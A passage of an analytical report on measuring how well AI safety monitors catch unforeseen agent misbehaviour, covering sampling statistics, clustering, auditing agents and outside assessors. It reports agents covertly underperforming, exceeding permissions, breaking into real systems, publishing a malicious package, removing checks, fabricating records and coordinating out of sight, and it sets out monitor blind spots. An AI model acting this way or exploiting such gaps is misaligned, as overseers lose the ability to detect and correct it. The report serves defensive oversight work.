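When somebody discovers real misbehaviour without the monitor, for example through a bill, an outage or a researcher's stalled project, the company can get the evidence it needs by checking whether the monitor had flagged the transcript. There won't be many such cases, and, like staff reports, they will be biased towards misbehaviour that is easy to notice. The claim that the suite errs on the side of caution would look fairly plausible if the monitor had caught nine of the last ten, but much less so if most of them resembled the Astra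 sessions of August.

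## What test results can say about risks nobody has imagined

Astra's covert underperformance got past OpenAI's monitors, but once researchers had noticed it they could describe it, and a red team could write planted cases for it. Nobody can do that for an unknown risk. The argument that a test suite can't measure how well a monitor handles unknown risks has three steps:

1. Somebody has to write each planted case, or build something that generates it.
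2. Somebody has to score the monitor's answer against a description of what counts as misbehaviour.
3. The results therefore show a miss only if the generator has produced the misbehaviour and the description covers it. If a kind of misbehaviour lies outside both, the results can't show a miss, however many cases the suite contains.

OpenAI accepts much the same point about testing its models, writing that its tests are proxies because nobody can put a model in every possible environment. This reasoning is sound, but it supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to.

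### How much the argument rules out

A generator can produce behaviour its builders didn't have in mind. A language model that writes transcripts from catalogue entries will mostly stay within the catalogue, but a real agent in a staged environment may do something nobody planned. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes an odd example of unplanned behaviour. A user asked an unreleased model for the lakes larger than five square kilometres, and the model found the answer with Python. Its instructions asked for a browser citation, so it uploaded the file to the internet without asking so it could cite it. A red team writing tests about citations would probably have planned for an invented source rather than an upload like this.

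Red teams sometimes find, by chance, risks that nobody had imagined. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six exercises on models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and others. In every exercise, the red team found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. These exercises tested models rather than monitors, but testers can add a new kind of misbehaviour to a monitor's catalogue the same day they find it.

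A test suite's scoring can hide a risk nobody had imagined. Suppose engineers run an agent afresh on a benign lookalike, in which it has permission to delete two folders. It deletes them, then posts a list of their contents on a public website. The monitor flags the run, but because the case is labeled "do not flag", the suite records a false alarm. An engineer who then tunes the monitor to stop flagging such runs makes it ignore a real problem. Engineers can prevent this by reading the false alarms before fixing them. But if the monitor also misses the problem, the suite records a correct answer and nobody has a reason to examine the run.

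The argument also concerns only what test results can show. A monitor may well catch kinds of misbehaviour that no test contains, particularly if its instructions are broad. For example, OpenAI's Layer 1 reviewer looks for unauthorised actions in general, so it can object when an agent puts a file online without permission, even if its instructions don't mention lakes.

IT-Online also describes a less clear case, in which a research model inserted unrelated instructions into the summaries it used to continue its work. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. Some of the instructions told the model to disregard its normal constraints. A reviewer with a broad brief might flag such a summary or take it for garbled text.

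So the detection rate on unlisted kinds is unknown, which is different from zero. If *u* is the share of misbehaviour that belongs to unlisted kinds:

```
overall detection rate  =  (1 − u) × rate on listed kinds
                           +    u  × rate on unlisted kinds
```

A test suite estimates the monitor's catch rate only for the kinds of risk it lists. Suppose that rate is 83%, and let *u* be the share of cases that are of unlisted kinds. If *u* is a tenth, the overall catch rate could be from 75% to 85%. If *u* is a half, it could be from 42% to 92%. Engineers have ways to estimate both *u* and the catch rate on unlisted kinds, but each method relies on an assumption that an unknown risk could break.

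### Holding back a whole family

To estimate the rate on unlisted kinds, engineers can pretend not to know about one that they do know. They take a whole family of planted cases, such as everything involving other people's credentials, and remove it from the material used to tune the monitor. They tune the monitor on what is left, then measure its detection rate on the missing family. Repeating this for each family in turn gives a table like this one, with invented figures:

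| Family | Detection rate with the family in the tuning set | With the family held back |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deletes another team's data | 85% | 80% |
| Uses somebody else's credentials | 75% | 70% |
| Hides an obstacle from the user | 95% | 60% |
| Leaves its sandbox | 40% | 15% |
| Average | 74% | 56% |

The monitor loses few points on the top two families, presumably because it learns much the same thing from other cases about exceeding permissions. It loses 35 points on hidden obstacles, which suggests that it had learned to recognise those particular cases but had learned little about concealment in general. This finding is useful even to someone concerned only with known risks.

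Testers have to remove the held-out family from everything used to build the monitor, including the examples in its prompt and the cases used to set its threshold. If a transcript belongs to several families, such as one in which the agent deletes a folder and then lies about it, they have to remove it when they hold out any of those families. The test matters most for monitors that learn from examples, such as OpenAI's activation probes.

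In 1998, the US defence research agency DARPA funded a test of intrusion detection systems, which watch computers and networks for attacks. Six research groups tuned their systems on seven weeks of data. The systems were then tested on two more weeks of data, which included attacks absent from the first seven. Richard Lippmann and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reported that the best systems detected between 63% and 93% of the old attacks, depending on the category, at ten false alarms a day. They did much worse on new attacks in two categories, denial of service and break-ins by remote users, missing roughly half.

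Those systems relied largely on rules, and a language model trained on descriptions of thousands of attacks should generalise better. John McHugh also criticised the evaluation in 2000, partly because nobody had shown that its artificial background traffic resembled real traffic. Still, a system that detects 90% of the attacks its builders know and half of the others is a reasonable warning to anyone who has tested only with known attacks.

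The 1998 attacks were new to the six groups but not to Lincoln Laboratory, whose staff had put them in the test. Engineers likewise choose which family to hold back from a list of families somebody has imagined. The average of 56% is therefore an estimate for another imagined family, and a rough one if the list has only ten. Families that nobody has imagined are unlikely to be a random sample from the same pool. People may have missed them because they look like ordinary work, which would also make them harder for a monitor to spot.

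Removing 20 planted cases of credential theft also doesn't make it a risk nobody has imagined. Whoever wrote "look for unauthorised actions" in the monitor's instructions knew about credential theft, and the monitor's language model was trained on text about it.

Splitting the test cases by date comes closer to testing for real novelty. Engineers could test a monitor they had finished by August 2026 on the misbehaviour OpenAI disclosed in September. Nobody could have tuned the monitor on those cases, unless OpenAI's engineers had already seen them internally. But OpenAI made only six disclosures, all about misbehaviour that somebody had eventually noticed.

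### Counting the behaviours seen only once

The share *u* needs a different approach. Suppose an agent does 1,000 runs of ordinary work, and a reader notes the unwanted behaviour, if any, in each. Some behaviours turn up again and again, and eight turn up exactly once. Good-Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next run will show something new:

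```
chance of a new behaviour  ≈  behaviours seen exactly once ÷ runs
                           =  8 ÷ 1,000
                           =  0.8%
```

Behaviours the reader has seen can give information about those the reader has not. Any one of the 1,000 runs, had it come last, would have surprised the reader only if its behaviour appeared in none of the other 999. That is true of exactly eight runs, so the chance that the 1,001st run will surprise the reader should be about 8 in 1,000.

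The 0.8% also estimates the share of all runs that show a kind of behaviour the reader hasn't yet seen, or about 8,000 in a million runs of the same kind of work. If 40 of the 1,000 runs (4%) showed unwanted behaviour, then unseen kinds make up about 0.8% out of 4%, so *u* is roughly a fifth once the engineers have added everything they saw to the catalogue.

With only eight one-off behaviours, the true figure could easily be half or twice the estimate by chance alone. The estimate also depends on how the reader labels behaviours. If the reader files "uploads a file in order to cite it" and "uploads a file in order to share it" separately, they count as two one-off behaviours, but if the reader files them together, they become one behaviour seen twice and drop out of the count. A reader with broader categories might find three one-off behaviours in the same transcripts instead of eight, and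 would report 0.3%.

The estimate also ignores how harmful a behavior is. All 8,000 runs could involve nothing worse than fussy formatting, and a sandbox escape that happens once in a million runs would barely change the figure.

### What software testers learned from ecologists

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) introduced estimates like this to fuzzing, testing in which a program called a fuzzer feeds software enormous numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail. At the time, Google's fuzzing service was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 projects. Yet a researcher who had run a fuzzer for a week without finding a vulnerability had no sound way to estimate how likely the fuzzer was to find one later.

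Ecologists face the same difficulty when they survey a rainforest. They catch a sample of insects, see some species many times and others once, and know they have missed many more. They estimate that Earth has 8.7 million species, of which two centuries of work have classified only about 14%. Böhme treated each input to a program as a captured animal, and the program's resulting behaviour, such as the path it took through the code, as the animal's species. He proposed that the rare species a fuzzer has found carry information about those it hasn't. If the fuzzer needed a million inputs to find its rarest behaviour, any behaviour it hasn't found is probably rarer.

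He tested this with AFL, a widely used fuzzer, running it for 8.2 months in total on six open-source programs that matter for security. The estimates had fairly low bias and high precision, and both improved as the fuzzer generated more inputs. This result wasn't guaranteed, because AFL breaks an assumption of the ecologists' formulas by building new inputs from earlier ones that produced interesting results instead of sampling at random.

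In *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme describes how to use the estimate when testing has exposed no errors. An error would be something new, so the chance of anything new is an upper bound on the chance of an error. If none of the 1,000 runs of the agent above included a sandbox escape, the chance of one on the next run is at most about 0.8%. That bound is too loose to be comforting for rare and serious events, but it is based on data.

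Böhme limits his claims to behaviour within the fuzzer's search space and to faults that the accompanying analysis can detect. If a fuzzer generates only image files, its results don't show how the program handles text.

The remaining bugs also get harder to find, because a fuzzer finds the common ones early and then mostly finds them again. Böhme and Brandon Falk studied this in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), using more than four processor-years of fuzzing on almost 300 open-source programs. With twice as many machines, the same fuzzer finds the known bugs in half the time. But finding each additional bug within 24 hours might require doubling the machines again. At that rate, five more bugs would take 32 times as many machines, and ten more about 1,000 times as many.

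If testing agents is like fuzzing, a company that runs its suite ten times as often will confirm known failures much sooner but find few new ones. However, the fuzzing result applies only to adding machines that run the same fuzzer. A different generator may quickly find failures that the old one would have taken years to reach, which is a reason to spend money on a second method before running more copies of the current one.

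### Two teams and their overlap

Capture-recapture uses two searches to estimate how many problems both have missed. Suppose two red teams work separately on the same agent. Team A finds 30 kinds of misbehaviour, team B finds 24, and 12 are on both lists.

Team A found 12 of team B's 24, or half. If team B's finds are a fair sample of everything there is to find, then team A found about half of everything, and 30 is half of 60:

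```
estimated total    =  30 × 24 ÷ 12   =  60
found so far       =  30 + 24 − 12   =  42
still to be found  =  60 − 42        =  18
```

The error seeding described earlier is a version of this calculation in which engineers create one of the two lists by planting the errors on it. With numbers this small, the count of missing kinds could be anywhere from about six to about 40 through chance alone.

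A larger problem is that red teams share blind spots. If both teams learned from the same courses and read the same incident reports, they will find many of the same things. Suppose this raises the overlap to 18. The estimated total falls to 40, and since the teams have found 36, only four appear to remain. Two teams that think alike will therefore produce a lower estimate of what they have missed. The estimate also stays the same if there are another 60 kinds that nothing either team would try could uncover.

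Feffer and colleagues report that crowdsourced testers typically had between 30 and 50 minutes for a task and concentrated on risk areas where they could easily get a harmful answer. Two crowds working under those conditions would probably overlap heavily and avoid the same difficult areas. The formula can also overestimate the total. If the teams divide the catalogue between them to save time and overlap on only three kinds, it gives 240.

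Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the early 1990s to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected a document or program. In 2000, Lionel Briand and colleagues compared such estimates with the actual numbers of defects. With too few inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. A company that wants to use the method on agents should have more than two red teams with different backgrounds, and two teams made of language models from the same developer would be close to the worst choice.

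### Forecasting rare behaviour that somebody has defined

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem. A developer knows which behaviour it is worried about and has not seen it in tests with 1,000 prompts, but the model will receive millions of prompts once it is in use.

Their method measures how close each prompt came. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that the model's answer to it shows the behaviour. A prompt that fails ten times in a row might still succeed once in 10,000 attempts, and most of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that these rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. If *p(n)* is the elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt to expect among *n*, then approximately:

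```
−log p(n)  =  C × n^(−k)
```

The developer estimates the constants *C* and *k* from the ten riskiest prompts in the test, then extends the curve. In this invented example, each tenfold increase in prompts halves the number of zeros:

| Number of prompts | Chance that the riskiest one elicits the behaviour |
|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |
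| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 3 |

A developer who stopped at 1,000 prompts and looked only at the answers would probably have seen nothing.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological agents, using Claude models from 2024. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast how risky the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. It was too low, which makes a model look safer than it is, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

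They also tested three kinds of misaligned action: seeking power, avoiding shutdown, and copying the model's own weights or other important information elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by about 5 percentage points on average. These tests used multiple-choice questions, and a model's choice between two listed actions may not reliably predict what an agent does over several hours with shell access.

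Forecasts like these help a red team set priorities for a monitor's test suite. If a behaviour in the catalogue has never appeared in testing but is forecast to appear several times a month in real use, the red team should write more planted cases for it now. The method can't add new behaviours to the catalogue, because it can only forecast a behaviour that already has a yes-or-no test.

### What all of these methods need

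Each method requires a generator that stays the same and somebody or something that can recognise a case when it appears:

| Method | What has to stay the same | How a new case gets recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back families | The pool of ideas the families come from | Labels that the red team wrote beforehand |
| Good-Turing | The agent and the work it does | A reader who notices the behaviour and can tell it from others |
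| Capture-recapture | The agent, and two teams searching the same ground | Judges who agree when two findings are the same |
| Forecasts by Jones and colleagues | The mix of prompts in testing and in use | A yes-or-no test for a defined behaviour |

The first requirement fails whenever the agent gets a new model or a new tool. The 0.8% applies to the old agent's behaviour on the old work, and there is no formula for applying it to the new agent. Jones and colleagues say they did not study changes in the mix of prompts. They hope that past use represents future use for many risks, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people use models in new settings.

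The harder requirement is that whoever reads the sessions must recognise unwanted behaviour. Someone making a Good-Turing count of Astra's coding sessions in early August 2026, before OpenAI's researchers noticed the underperformance, would have filed most of the affected sessions under "no unwanted behaviour", because careful programmers also add prerequisites and report obstacles. The underperformance would not have been counted as a behaviour seen once, or seen at all, so the estimate would have understated the risk of the kind of misbehaviour it is meant to cover.

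These estimates are best read as lower limits on the number of risks that remain unfound. A high Good-Turing figure or a small overlap between teams' findings is good evidence that the catalogue has gaps. If the Good-Turing figure is low, this way of looking has stopped finding new risks, which could mean that few remain or that whoever reads the results can't recognise them.

### The complaint that red teams look in too few places

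If the generator and the reader set the limits, it matters how widely red teams search. Feffer and colleagues found that red teams often search narrowly even when their instructions are broad, as the crowdsourced testers did. In all but two of the 104 research papers they surveyed, the researchers started with a type of risk in mind. Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater".

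Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red-teaming began as an exercise in questioning assumptions, and that AI companies have reduced it to looking for flaws in a finished model. They say this overlooks problems that arise when models, tools and people interact. They want red teams to include policy and domain specialists as well as engineers, and to be involved with a system from proposal to retirement.

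In one of OpenAI's September disclosures, models used an internal software repository as a message board, exchanging requests across separate training samples while they looked for missing input files, IT-Online reports. A test suite that gives the monitor one transcript at a time has no cases like this. To create one, the red team would have to plant a set of transcripts that are unremarkable separately but worrying together, and it would do so only if somebody had first thought of the agents as a group.

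In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well red teaming works. It says the aim is to go beyond safety benchmarks for the model alone and imitate real attacks on whole systems. Doing so would answer part of Majumdar and colleagues' criticism, at least for attacks from outside.

Narrow tests are useful because they find and remove known failures, which probably account for much of what goes wrong. Majumdar and colleagues themselves note that real attacks are often less sophisticated than the ones in academic papers. Feffer and colleagues call existing evaluations "necessary but perhaps insufficient", which is a criticism of relying on them alone.

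Whether the defence works depends on how much damage unlisted incidents do, as an invented example shows. Suppose 90% of incidents are of listed kinds, and engineers raise the monitor's detection rate on those from 60% to 83%. The monitor now catches another 21 of every 100 incidents, while a perfect method for unlisted kinds could add at most ten. But if an unlisted incident does 20 times as much damage on average, because nobody has prepared for it, unlisted incidents account for about 69% of all damage, and the same improvement prevents only 7% of the total.

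Critics and defenders therefore disagree partly about how bad the surprises will be, which no detection rate can settle. The July breach of Hugging Face suggests that a single surprise can outweigh many skipped tests and hidden obstacles. But sandbox escapes were already on everyone's list of known risks, and the July failure was a failure of scope.

Feffer and colleagues recommend that red teams publish the important risk areas they knowingly left untested. For a monitor, that would mean publishing the detection rates together with a list of the catalogue entries that had no planted cases. The list can't include an unknown risk, but an outsider who reads it and the detection rates might think of a risk missing from both.

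## Methods that search for risks no test describes

Companies can add a new kind of misbehaviour to the catalogue only after somebody has noticed it, so they need ways to find misbehaviour that don't depend on the catalogue. They can read records of what agents have done, try to provoke something new, or listen to people outside the monitoring team who happen to see a problem. Most of these methods are poor at finding an event that happens only once.

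### Reading a random sample of what the monitor let through

The simplest method is to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts, as OpenAI does with 5% of the activity its activation probes do not flag.

Suppose a behaviour occurs *n* separate times, and the review has a chance *q* of both picking and recognising each instance. Then:

```
chance of finding at least one instance  =  1 − (1 − q)ⁿ
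```

With 5% sampling and a reviewer who recognises every instance of the behaviour they read, *q* is 0.05, and the behaviour has to occur 59 times before the company has a 95% chance of finding it. If the reviewer recognises only half of those instances, *q* drops to 0.025 and the behaviour has to occur 119 times.

| Times the behaviour occurs | Reviewer recognises every instance | Reviewer recognises half |
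|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 59 | 95% | 78% |
| 119 | 99.8% | 95% |

An event that happens once a day reaches 59 instances in about two months, while one that happens once a month takes nearly five years. The instances also have to be separate. If the sample selects whole sessions, an agent that deletes 59 files in one session counts as one instance.

Uneven sampling can improve the odds without any extra reading. Take a company with 90,000 transcripts of routine work and 10,000 from unusual workloads, such as new tools or security research. A flat 5% means 5,000 transcripts. The same 5,000 could instead consist of 2% of the routine work and 32% of the unusual work. A behaviour confined to the unusual workloads then needs only eight instances for a 95% chance of discovery, while one confined to routine work needs 149. This is a good trade if surprises are likelier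 in new settings. (Engineers can still estimate overall rates, as long as they weight each transcript to allow for the uneven sampling.)

OpenAI's sample leaves out frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic, which skip the probes. The Layer 1 reviewer examines all of that traffic, which is a fuller check than the sample would give, but finding what the reviewer misses would require sampling the traffic it lets through. OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic among its monitor tests, and these may include such sampling.

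Neither Diario TI nor NDTV Profit mentions a discovery from the 5% sample. The sampled activity also goes to an AI reviewer, so an unlisted behaviour is found only if that reviewer flags it. People could read some of it instead, and their notes would provide the counts for a Good-Turing estimate, but reading 5,000 transcripts at five minutes each would take about 417 hours.

### Grouping transcripts without preset categories

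A person who reads transcripts one at a time may not notice that 300 of them have something odd in common. Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, built a tool for finding such patterns and described it in *Clio* (2024). It works in stages:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, for instance by stating what the user wanted.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar numbers.
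3. A clustering algorithm groups the summaries that lie close together.
4. A language model names and describes each group and arranges the groups into a hierarchy.
5. An analyst browses the result.

Clio groups conversations without being told which groups to look for. To check its accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, against 5% for random guessing. That is a good result for sorting, but because the researchers chose the topics, it doesn't measure how often Clio finds misbehaviour nobody expected.

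The better evidence that these methods can discover risks comes from real use. Clio found a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce search engine spam. Each conversation looked harmless on its own, and the network became visible only when the conversations were grouped. Comparing Clio's groups with the results of Anthropic's existing classifiers also revealed harmful conversations that the classifiers had missed and harmless ones they had flagged, such as questions about combat in fantasy games.

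Clio drops very small groups to protect users' privacy, so its output would omit a single catastrophic conversation. A company studying its own agents could lower the minimum size, but one transcript still can't form a pattern. Clio has no preset categories, but the model writes its summaries in response to preset questions. If those summaries record only what the user asked for, Clio will group a session in which the agent quietly did half the job with thousands in which it did all of it. Clustering might well have exposed Astra's covert underperformance, but only if the summaries had recorded whether the agent finished the work.

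In 2025 Anthropic described a related method, hierarchical summarisation, for models that operate a computer. A model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, which helps reviewers spot harm that is visible only in aggregate, such as a click farm. NDTV Profit reports that alignment reviewers at OpenAI compare reports across cases to find recurring patterns. Those reports come from cases that earlier layers have escalated, so reviewers can use them to connect suspected cases but not to find a case that nobody suspected.

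Anomaly detection instead looks for transcripts that resemble no group, and it can pick up a single event. But agents do a lot of strange, harmless work, and somebody has to read whatever the detector selects. If it selects the oddest one in 1,000 from a million transcripts, somebody has to read 1,000 transcripts, most of which will probably come from a new project or an unusual file format. A sandbox escape has a fair chance of being selected, but a needless prerequisite in a coding task has almost none because it looks like ordinary caution.

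### Searching old records with a new question

OpenAI's 21 July 2026 disclosure of the Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to check whether Claude had ever reached the internet from a test that was supposed to be sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search, which covered 141,006 stored evaluation runs. Staff began on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, and had identified three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April.

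The incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open, and Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. One model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

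The three incidents occurred in just six runs, or about one in 23,500. A random 5% sample would have contained roughly 7,050 runs and had a 26% chance of including at least one of the six. The targeted search did far better because it looked for a specific sign, which Anthropic knew to look for only after someone else had been surprised. A search that relies on such a sign can't find a wholly unfamiliar kind of risk.

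Even with the right question, the search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic later explained that it had relied on AI agents to search so that it could disclose the incidents quickly, and that the agents had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff found that set in August while preparing material for METR. By then, the incident it contained had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

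Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs such as public web addresses narrowed these to 9.2 million, just under 2%, which Claude reviewed. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Finding the four again is reassuring, although the staff who designed the search already knew what they looked like.

AI reviewers in general warrant some caution. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach, found that analyses by AI agents were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes him and adds that his team had so much material that it had to delegate much of its reading to such agents.

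A company can search only the records it has kept. A commentary in SC Media describes how logs expire and configurations change until nobody can tell which runs used a faulty environment. It recommends keeping a dated record of every evaluation run, with the environment version, network policy and safeguards in use. Irregular, the outside evaluator that supplied the exercises in Anthropic's incidents, later traced its customers' disclosures to one underlying problem in a single scenario. With records like these, an evaluator could tell every affected customer as soon as one of them discovered the fault.

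### Auditors that try to cause trouble

The methods described so far rely on an agent misbehaving during its ordinary work, whereas an auditing agent creates situations in which the agent might misbehave. In Petri, the tool that AISI adapted for its sabotage tests, the auditor builds a scenario from a researcher's short instruction, such as "see whether the agent hides a mistake from its manager". The auditor can return to an earlier point and try another approach. A judge model then scores each transcript on a list of qualities, and the researcher reads the worst-scoring transcripts.

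When Anthropic released Petri in October 2025, it reported a trial with 111 instructions and 14 models. The auditors found deception and attempts to undermine oversight. More surprisingly, some models tried to report their employer to outsiders for conduct that was plainly harmless in the scenario, such as releasing clean water into the sea. Version 2.0, released in January 2026, added 70 instructions and a filter meant to keep the scenarios the auditor invents realistic.

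Petri's output depends heavily on the judge's instructions. The original judge scored 36 qualities. If an agent does something harmful that none of them describes, the transcript may score too low for anyone to read it. Researchers can reduce this risk by also asking the judge an open question, such as what a careful supervisor would object to, and by reading a few low-scoring transcripts at random. These steps don't help if the behaviour looks harmless to both the judge and the researcher.

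OpenAI reports that its auditing agents, which get considerable computing power, have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks, trying to cross sandbox boundaries to recover lost data, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. Any catalogue of risks would include the first two, but fabricating replacement records is less obvious and is a good example of what this kind of search can add.

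Anthropic's experience is less encouraging. It audits every model before release with an internal tool that can do more than the public Petri, but those audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as the July search did. Earlier audits had found milder forms of the same problems, which Anthropic calls recklessness and biased reasoning (reading the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on). But nobody had tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope, although the auditors could have built one. Anthropic expects that other gaps remain.

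Once Anthropic knew what to build, the tool produced the behaviour easily. In a simulated version of the exercise, Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the PyPI incident, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic warns against taking these rates at face value, because the auditor tries to provoke misbehaviour and nobody knows how often such conditions arise in real use. The models also acted harmfully only when they correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. So an audit can show that a model is capable of a kind of misbehaviour, but not how often to expect it.

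### Paying people to find confident mistakes

A monitor's most dangerous error is to score a harmful transcript as perfectly safe. Engineers tend to examine transcripts that score just below the alert threshold, so a transcript with a very low score gets no attention.

*Beat the Machine* (2015), by Josh Attenberg, Panagiotis Ipeirotis and Foster Provost, describes a way to find such errors. Their classifiers sorted web pages for advertisers, who don't want their adverts to appear next to hate speech or pornography. The researchers paid people online to find pages that a classifier got wrong, and the reward grew with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer.

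People working under this scheme found more errors than conventional testing did, and many more errors where the classifier was confident. The errors also tended to cluster in whole areas that the classifier had never learned about, and each such area could become an entry in a catalogue.

A company could offer its staff the same bargain for stored transcripts, paying the largest bonus for real misbehaviour that the monitor had scored close to zero. An independent judge would need to confirm each find, or people would be paid for ingenious arguments that a harmless transcript was harmful. People search where they expect to succeed, so they will crowd into an area once somebody has found it profitable. To counter this, the company might pay less for the tenth example of a problem than for the first.

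Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues at Stanford and Microsoft tried to direct the search instead, in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2017). In their standard example, a classifier trained only on black dogs and on white and brown cats labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence. Their method sorts the classifier's high-confidence cases into groups with shared features. A person labels a few cases from each group, and the method then uses more of the remaining labels on groups where errors have turned up, while still occasionally trying the others.

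A guided search could save a lot of reading when checking a monitor. For example, a monitor might confidently clear 10,000 transcripts, 60 of which contain misbehaviour, all among the 500 that involve a customer database. A reviewer who reads 200 at random would find about one of the 60. A guided search might need its first 50 transcripts to identify the database group, but the next 150, drawn from that group, would include about 18 of them.

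Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on text and images, including reviews and pictures of cats and dogs. For the same number of labels, it found more errors that the model had made with high confidence than the alternatives did. The method relies on errors sharing some visible feature, as the white dogs did. If an agent misbehaves in a single session that has nothing in common with any other, guided search is no better than chance.

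### Reports from staff, users and other organisations

OpenAI learned about Astra's covert underperformance because its researchers' work had stalled. Reports from people affected by a problem take almost no effort to collect, and people can report that something seems off without having a category for it. But this depends on those people being able to tell that they are affected, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached could not.

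Outside testers can also uncover unanticipated risks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported an incident from its own testing, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Unlike Anthropic, AISI had deliberately given the model internet access for its test.

Users also reveal problems without meaning to. OpenAI has described a method in which a reasoning model reads real conversations, looks for signs in the user's reactions that something went wrong, and works out what it was. OpenAI says this can expose misbehaviour that users haven't recognised. The method depends on users' reactions, so it has little evidence to use when an agent runs alone for ten hours.

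In November 2026 OpenAI arranged for outsiders to come in and look. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations. OpenAI's stated hope is that they will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Their assignments differ:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the existing tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within that run.
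- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them aligned or under control, and whether their reasoning would give them away. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that it may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review the scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes.
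- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

METR's task comes closest to a search for unlisted risks in what an agent has done, and Transluce's task could find gaps in the catalogue. But all four assessors work within a scope agreed in advance, and the most useful unexpected finding may lie outside it. thezvi points out that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that OpenAI limits whom they may talk to, which falls well short of the "employee-like" access its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

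Restrictions on which employees assessors can talk to seriously hinder the search for risks that no test describes. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says of employees that "They help you find your blind spots", in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who has wondered for months about a strange log entry may mention it over lunch, but is unlikely to be put on a list of approved contacts because of it. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The assessors had published no findings when they announced the pilots, so it is too early to judge how useful the access is.

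### Cost, delay and events that happen once

These ratings are rough judgements, and a company's own costs could differ a good deal.

| Method | Cost | Delay before discovery | One-off catastrophic events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random review | Low with an AI reviewer, high with people | Days for common behaviour, years for rare | Poor, with a 5% chance at 5% sampling |
| Grouping | Low per transcript | Until a group is large enough to notice | Very poor |
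| Anomaly detection | Low to run, high to read | Hours or days | Fair, if the event looks unusual |
| Retrospective search | High for a large archive | Often months | Good at finding them, too late to prevent them |
| Auditing agents | High, mostly computing | None, since they can work before release | Fair, if they create the right conditions |
| Paid search for errors | Moderate | Weeks | Poor |
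| Reports from staff and outsiders | Low | Days to months | Good if the damage is visible, but again too late |
| Embedded assessors | High, mostly expert time | Months | Fair, within the agreed scope |

Most of these methods find an event only after it has happened, which is little help when even one occurrence would be unacceptable. Auditing agents are the main exception because they can produce the event in a simulation first. Embedded assessors can too, if they run their own experiments. This is a reason to pay for auditing, even though Anthropic's audits missed the conditions that mattered, and to spend part of the budget on making the auditors' scenarios more unusual.

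Grouping transcripts and reviewing them at random are cheaper than using auditors, and these methods still handle most routine cases. They are suited to finding a behaviour that appears in 300 transcripts a month, which auditors would waste time rediscovering.

### From a discovery to a planted case

A discovery improves the test suite only after someone turns it into a rule and a set of transcripts. Three of the discoveries above could become cases like these. Anthropic's simulation of its incidents is real, but the other details are illustrative.

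| Discovery and method | Catalogue entry | Planted case | Benign lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|
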